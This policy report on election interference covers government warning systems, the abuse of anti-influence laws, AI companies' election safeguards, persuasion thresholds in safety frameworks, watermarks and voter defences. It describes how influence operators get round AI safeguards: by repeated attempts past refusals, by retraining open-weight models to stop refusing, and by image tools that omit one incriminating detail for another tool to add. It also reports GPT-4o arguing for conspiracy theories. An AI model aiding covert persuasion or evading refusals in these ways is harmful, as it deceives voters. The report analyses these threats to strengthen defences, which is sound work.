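France set up VIGINUM in 2021 within a security office that answers to the prime minister. It looks for operations that involve a foreign actor, make clearly false or misleading claims, spread them deliberately on a large scale by artificial means, and threaten the country's basic interests. It documents these operations, but ministers decide whether to accuse a foreign state. A committee headed by a senior judge monitors VIGINUM's work.

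VIGINUM has also published technical evidence that outsiders can check, including its 2024 report on Portal Kombat, the network now suspected of trying to influence AI models. But its conditions might not cover an operation that spread accurate reports of police shootings under a false name, because the claims would be true.

Sweden's agency, created in 2022, deals only with foreign influence and can issue public warnings without a minister approving each one. In its first weeks it faced false claims, spreading partly from abroad, that Swedish social workers were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency could respond early because it didn't have to show that an election was in danger. But some parents had real complaints about social services, and people may dismiss these more easily once officials have linked the subject to foreign disinformation.

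Canada's protocol, introduced in 2019, has the highest threshold. A panel that includes the country's top civil servant and the prime minister's national security adviser decides by consensus, and the prime minister has no veto. In the 2021 campaign, false claims about the Conservative politician Kenny Chiu spread on the Chinese app WeChat. The panel judged that the claims didn't threaten the national election, so it said nothing, and Chiu lost his seat. A public inquiry later found that foreign interference might have affected a few districts in 2019 and 2021 but hadn't changed which party won.

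The threshold suited a national emergency but did not help Chiu's voters. In the 2025 campaign, a government task force held regular public briefings, and in one it described a WeChat operation about Mark Carney that it linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The panel never declared that the election was under threat. Using a low threshold for factual notices and a high one for declaring an election in danger seems better than using either alone, because officials can then correct a local rumour without making the whole country doubt the result.

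None of these countries has shown that its warnings protect votes. France and Canada at least set written conditions for issuing them, which makes it easier for outsiders to tell when officials have treated two parties differently.

### Governments that turn these powers on opponents

The strongest objection to such powers is that a government might use them against its domestic opponents by treating opposition as foreign influence. In Georgia, for example, the ruling party passed a law on foreign influence in 2024, modelled on Russian legislation. It covered any campaign group or news outlet that got more than a fifth of its income from abroad, even if no foreigner told it what to do. Georgia is a poor country where independent groups rely on foreign grants, so the law covered much of the organised criticism of the government. International IDEA describes how Georgian politicians also use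 the concept of disinformation, and the tools for countering it, against civil society and political rivals.

Even in the EU, a law against foreign influence can threaten the domestic opposition. In May 2023, months before an election, Poland's government created a commission that could bar people from many public offices for up to ten years if it found they had acted under Russian influence. Critics called the law "Lex Tusk" because the opposition leader, Donald Tusk, seemed to be its main target. That summer, after large protests and legal action by the European Commission, parliament removed the power to impose these bans.

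In the United States, officials feared that the government would use a claim of foreign interference to reject an election result. Raw Story reports that in 2025 political appointees asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and pass any flaws to the White House without telling the manufacturer. One former official thought the appointees might save the findings to challenge a result they disliked. CISA's staff said it couldn't be done, partly because colleagues with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up.

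By June 2026, voting officials worried that the Department of Homeland Security might try to undermine election results that Trump disliked (Parks 2026, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*). Democrats on the intelligence committees rehearsed how they would respond if he alleged foreign interference (CBS News, *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*). Any warning system that lets one politician declare an election compromised creates the risk that the politician will use it to undermine results they dislike.

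### Designs that make abuse harder

A law against false content is easier for a government to misuse against its opponents than a law based on conduct and origin. Suppose a minister says that an opposition party's popular video is Russian propaganda. Under a ban on false content, he only has to persuade whoever enforces it that the video is false, and political claims are often partly false. If the law instead covers conduct and origin, he needs evidence of secret payments, foreign control or fake accounts, which is harder to invent.

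A 2018 French law lets a judge order a platform to stop the spread of false claims before a national election, and the judge must decide within 48 hours. The law was first tested in 2019, when two opposition politicians used it against a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had said that protesters attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused to have the tweet removed. It found the claim exaggerated but not wholly invented, and saw no sign that anyone had spread it by artificial means. The law's conditions about how a claim is spread therefore helped keep the court from intervening in a domestic political dispute.

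Rules based on foreign origin also need a narrow definition of foreign influence. Georgia's law treated foreign funding as proof of it, while the American law requires evidence that someone acted at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. The American test protects a human rights group with a Swedish grant, but makes it harder to act against a group that needs no instructions because it already agrees with its sponsor. That drawback is probably acceptable, since the alternative is to punish people for agreeing with a foreign government.

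Independent decision-makers help only if politicians can't easily replace them. The EU's advertising regulation requires most of the authorities that enforce it to "structurally enjoy full independence" from political pressure. Canada relies on career civil servants, but the prime minister chooses who holds those posts. CISA's staff resisted the request about the voting machine, but the administration could still shrink the agency by about a third. Fixed terms and a panel with some members chosen by the opposition would offer more protection than a promise of independence.

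Courts can correct officials who act on weak evidence, provided they hear from the accused and see more than an intelligence summary. But courts can also act too hastily themselves, as Romania showed. Judges should be able to block a single advert or account quickly, but should need much stronger evidence to cancel a vote.

Outside researchers can check both the foreign operator and the government. With access to platform data, they could have tested the minister's claim by looking at whether the accounts sharing the video belonged to real people. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to such data. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts, less than three months before the 2024 US election.

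Researchers also need to see what officials ask platforms to do. If governments had to publish each request, with a short delay where an investigation required one, opposition parties could check whether the requests mostly concerned their own supporters. Under such a rule, people could have challenged the FBI's 2020 warnings while voting was still under way.

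## Safeguards in AI systems and defences for voters

AI companies can stop some foreign operations without a new law, by training models to refuse certain requests and by closing operators' accounts. A state that runs a model on its own computers can avoid both measures, so voters also need defences that work whatever software the attacker uses. Researchers have tested many such defences against false claims, but hardly any against one-sided arguments made from true claims.

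### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans using the company's tools to interfere in elections, discourage people from voting or deceive them about where AI-made content came from. It also bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even by campaigns that openly identify themselves. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing.

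Anthropic's rules focus on deception. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company forbids deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, but treats writing campaign material as a legitimate request.

The two approaches differ most when a foreign operator wants truthful messages in bulk. OpenAI can enforce its ban without finding out who the customer really is, whereas Anthropic's investigators need evidence of deception, such as a set of false personas. But OpenAI's rule also denies small, honest campaigns a cheap tool.

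Anthropic tested two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and reports that they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting past the safeguards. An operator who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

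1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%.

Refusals alone therefore won't stop a patient operator. But repeated attempts give the company's monitoring software and investigators more activity to detect, and closing the operator's account slows the operator down.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The test measured how much work an operator could hand over to a model and did not cover how many voters the model could persuade.

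### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

The leading developers also publish frameworks that set out which model abilities would call for extra protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way likely to cause additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot that moves voters by 10 percentage points would reach it.

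Google recommends weaker protection against theft for a model that could be used to manipulate people than for one that could automate AI research. Its reasons are that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for a gradual loss of trust, but less sense for a false story released two days before a vote.

Google DeepMind's nine manipulation experiments also show how hard it is to test AI's ability to manipulate people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. A reassuring result about dietary supplements is therefore weak evidence that a model could not manipulate voters. The company has used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, and is working out how to study deeply held personal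 beliefs ethically.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its risk framework in 2025. The original framework treated persuasion as one of four main risks, and the company promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" on any of them after safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a focus on severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion" and found it unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

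OpenAI's decision is consistent with that definition, since a foreign state could swing an election without killing anyone. But usage rules apply only once customers have the model, while a threshold requires the company to measure persuasiveness before release. Without that requirement, the public may not learn how persuasive a new model is until outside researchers test it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion either.

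### How the promises for the midterms held up

Before the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to direct voters to data from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting information. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes Google's further promises of invisible watermarks and extra limits on misleading election images. Microsoft made detailed commitments before the 2024 election, but *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no updated statement from the company by June. The article also found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In October senior Democrats in Congress pressed technology firms for stronger safeguards, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

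Independent tests suggest that chatbots handled familiar falsehoods well. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six models in June. When a question assumed something false or misleading about elections, such as fraud by non-citizens, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time.

The models did worse on practical questions about voting. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states where rules had recently changed or caused controversy, so the national error rate was probably lower. Even so, the models seem to have made ordinary mistakes about deadlines more often than they agreed with rumours of fraud, and such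 a mistake could make someone lose their vote without any foreign involvement.

In another test, nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two tests used different questions and standards, so their error rates aren't comparable.

Image generators were much easier to misuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that popular tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests in 2024. Ahmed reports that in 2026 researchers at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, got convincing fake election media from every tool they tried. Instead of refusing, some tools left out one incriminating detail, which another tool could add. By October ChatGPT consistently responded to such requests with cartoons,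 but two competitors had become more permissive since the spring. Companies had evidently learned to make their chatbots reject election myths in text, but most had not taken the same care with images.

### Models that a state runs for itself

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model privately, without a company seeing the conversations. They can also retrain the model not to refuse requests and switch off the software's watermark. Google acknowledges in its framework that people who have the weights may be able to remove any safeguards. Models with published weights are already good enough to persuade people, as the experiments with 19 models showed.

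This also weakens the case for restraint at other companies. When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers whether equally capable models with fewer safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add little risk. The reasoning is sound for each release, but if every developer follows it, they will all lower their standards to match the least careful developer.

The remaining defences don't depend on which model the attacker uses. A platform can remove a network of fake accounts whoever wrote the posts, a reporter can telephone the person in a video, and an election office can publish the correct polling hours. Safeguards on commercial models are still useful because some operators, such as the Russian and Iranian groups that OpenAI caught, use those models even though free ones are available.

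### Europe's ban on manipulation and its labelling rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

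A campaign chatbot could easily escape this ban. Suppose it makes only true claims, hides its sponsor and persuades a man to vote for a different candidate. Hiding the sponsor may count as deception, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the man's judgement was impaired and that voting differently was a significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, which protects ordinary campaigning but also allows a covert operator to argue that its chatbot is lawful persuasion.

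The act's labelling duties are due to start on 2 August 2026, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on sale until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. Developers must make AI-generated media detectable by software, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exemption that a fake news site could claim by inventing an editor.

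Even an accurate label saying that AI wrote a message may not protect readers from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy, such as letting universities pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. More than 90% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

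Labels on fake videos also give only partial protection. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them first that it was fake. Many of those who were warned still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A label on a forged accusation would therefore help some viewers, but others would still be influenced by it.

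Given these results, the EU can't expect labels to make AI persuasion much weaker, but disclosure still has uses. People may reasonably want to know that they are talking to a machine, even if knowing doesn't affect whether they are persuaded, and platforms can use labels to decide which posts to stop recommending.

### What watermarks and signatures prove

Companies mark AI-made media in two main ways. Google's SynthID hides a watermark, a faint pattern, in an image, sound or video. Software can detect it, often even after someone takes a screenshot. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The record can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI now uses both for images.

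| Result of a check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature from a known newsroom | The file hasn't changed since the newsroom signed it | Whether the scene was staged or the caption is true |
| An AI watermark | A tool that uses this watermark made or altered the file | Whether the content is misleading, or how much of it AI changed |
| Neither | Almost nothing | Whether the file is real, stripped of its marks, or made with a tool that adds none |

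The most common mistake is to treat the absence of a watermark as evidence that a picture is real. A foreign operator who knows about watermarks will use a tool that does not add them, so checking for one is least useful against the best-prepared fakes.

Marks also help only if somebody checks them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Chatbots are not a reliable substitute. Ahmed reports that most chatbots misjudged AI-made images, including their own, and still failed after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools.

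Signatures may be more useful for proving that something is genuine. If Kamala Harris's campaign had published signed photographs of the crowd at her plane in 2024, it could have shown that nobody had altered them since they were taken. Signing would make it harder for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. But most damaging footage comes from bystanders whose phones don't sign it, and people could become too ready to dismiss unsigned footage.

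### Questions about a claim nobody has checked

The tests of chatbots mostly used old rumours that fact-checkers had already checked. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, which was new and fell into what Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called a data void.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test between these extremes, with 30 questions about falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had spread over the previous eight months. Six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and were less likely than ordinary search results to leave one unchallenged. AI search summaries did worse than both. De la Fuente and colleagues report that about 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, so the summaries are probably the most urgent to fix.

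An assistant asked about a new accusation should first say that no reliable source has confirmed it. It should then say who is making the claim and when it first appeared, and link to any response from the person accused. In NPR's test, ChatGPT did something similar when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, pointing out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta's assistant, however, repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

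The assistant shouldn't call a new accusation against a politician false just because no newspaper has reported it. Some of these accusations are true, and the first evidence may come from an unknown person. The assistant can call the accusation "unconfirmed", which is accurate whether it turns out to be true or false, and the company can update the answer as evidence arrives.

Companies could also switch off AI summaries for election questions. In June Bernard found that Google's default search still appeared to do this, but by October it was summarising the claim about Talarico. Either Google had relaxed the policy or its software didn't classify a question about sexual abuse as one about an election. A rule against summarising recent, poorly sourced claims on any topic would be less likely to miss cases like this.

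Fact-checkers and officials can also publish reliable information where there is little of it. Morgan Wack, whose team studied DCWeekly, told NPR that AI assistants make more mistakes when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A short article that says what reporters have and haven't confirmed could therefore correct many AI answers, if the publisher lets AI search tools read it.

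### Teaching voters before the lie arrives

Prebunking can warn people about a technique or teach them specific facts. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested warnings about techniques, such as scapegoating and emotional language, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They showed short videos as YouTube adverts, then asked 22,632 users a single question within a day. People who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often than a control group. Such evidence from a real platform is rare, but the study measured whether people could recognise a technique in an example, not whether they would believe a real political lie.

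Some of these gains may come from general suspicion. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with games that teach manipulation techniques. Players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Giving voters facts about how elections work has produced more useful results. Caltech describes an experiment with more than 4,000 registered voters before the 2024 US election, in which AI used verified information to write articles in advance about five common election myths. Reading them reduced belief in the myths, and the effect was still detectable a week later. John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that information about election safeguards increased confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. A follow-up suggested that the increase came from the facts rather than the accompanying warning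 about misinformation. Election officials could therefore explain how they check ballots without first warning voters about misinformation.

How long prebunking lasts depends on the method. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of a game faded faster. Reminders helped the effects last. Prebunking videos that a government runs only once, in spring, probably won't protect many voters in November.

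Media literacy lessons also need repetition. When Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed Americans Facebook's tips for spotting false news, the share who rated a false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24%, but the tips had no significant effect in a largely rural sample in northern India. Sumitra Badrinathan (2021) found that an hour of face-to-face training in the Indian state of Bihar also failed to help on average. Badrinathan and other researchers later tested repeated classroom lessons there with more than 13,500 teenagers. The pupils became better at telling true from false, and the improvement was still there four months later. This is some of the strongest field evidence for any voter defence, though schools can't deliver such lessons during a campaign.

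### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

Fact-checks reliably make people's beliefs more accurate. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, a fact-check reduced belief in a false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In South Africa, Jeremy Bowles and colleagues (2025) sent people regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months, and recipients also became better at spotting false claims they hadn't seen before.

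Correcting a false belief doesn't necessarily change a vote. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues (2020) showed people misleading claims by Marine Le Pen about immigration, then gave some of them the correct figures. The claims increased support for her, and the figures improved people's knowledge but did not undo that increase. Corrections probably do more good when the belief determines what someone does, for example when a voter who thought the polls were closed learns that they are open and can still go and vote.

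Conversations with AI can change more stubborn beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The theories included fraud in the 2020 election, so the method could help with beliefs that undermine trust in results. As with AI persuasion in general, it is hard to get people to take part.

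The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a theory that people were unsure about. Arguments for the theory raised belief about as much as arguments against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs.

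### Accurate facts, chosen to mislead

Requiring AI systems to be accurate works against conspiracy theories because few true facts support them. It works less well against attacks on candidates, because almost every politician has a real record that an opponent can use. Suppose a senator voted 40 times to raise pensions and three times to cut them, and a chatbot tells pensioners only about the three cuts. A fact-checker would have to rate every statement true. Prebunking against false claims would not help either, and a watermark would show only that AI wrote the message.

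Research on vaccines shows how much harm such material can do. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments with records of what Facebook users saw in early 2021. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. The unflagged posts included a widely seen news story that correctly reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. Flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. The estimate relies on predicted effects and may not apply to elections, but a policy that removed every flagged falsehood would have missed most of the estimated harm.

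Software doesn't yet offer a good solution. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to identify persuasion techniques in synthetic text. The models easily recognised appeals to fear or authority, but several scored below 0.2 out of 1 on red herrings, which distract readers from the issue. A misleading selection of facts should be even harder to spot, because the evidence is in what the text leaves out. However, these were older models, and newer ones with web search might find the senator's other 40 votes.

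Telling voters that an AI system is biased is the most promising defence with some evidence behind it. In the experiment where ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, a warning that it was biased against people's own party reduced its effect by about 28%. Most of the effect remained, and the method can also do harm, since here the warning weakened a truthful correction. Voters could also ask a different assistant for the best case on the other side. This addresses the actual problem of missing information, but researchers have yet to show how many voters would do it or how much it would protect them.

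### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well experiments or tests support them, with the best supported first. A safeguard can rank high for doing a narrow task well, such as correcting a belief, without being shown to protect an election.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main threat it addresses | Still works if the attacker runs its own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
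| Specific fact-checks | Experiments in several countries; effects last weeks | Fabricated scandals, lies about voting | Yes |
| Facts about election safeguards, given early | Experiments in the US and Brazil | Rumours of a rigged vote | Yes |
| Repeated media literacy lessons | Large field experiment; effects last months | Falsehoods in general | Yes |
| AI conversations that correct beliefs | Experiments; effects last two months | Entrenched beliefs about fraud | Yes, if people take part |
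| Warnings about manipulation techniques | Experiments and a small effect on YouTube | Mass covert advertising | Yes |
| Careful answers from assistants | Tests of answers, not of voters | Material planted for AI assistants | Yes |
| Refusals and account monitoring | Company tests and published cases | AI conversation at scale, forged media | No |
| Watermarks and signatures | Technical tests; patchy use by platforms | Fabricated scandals | Signatures on genuine media only |
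| Labels saying that AI made a message | Experiments find little or no protection | AI-written persuasion | No, because the attacker won't add them |

Narrowly targeted messages are a problem for nearly all of these safeguards because fact-checkers rarely see them. Election offices can partly avoid this problem by telling every voter in advance when, where and how to vote. A voter who already has the right date from her county is harder to fool with a message giving the wrong one, even if nobody else sees that message.
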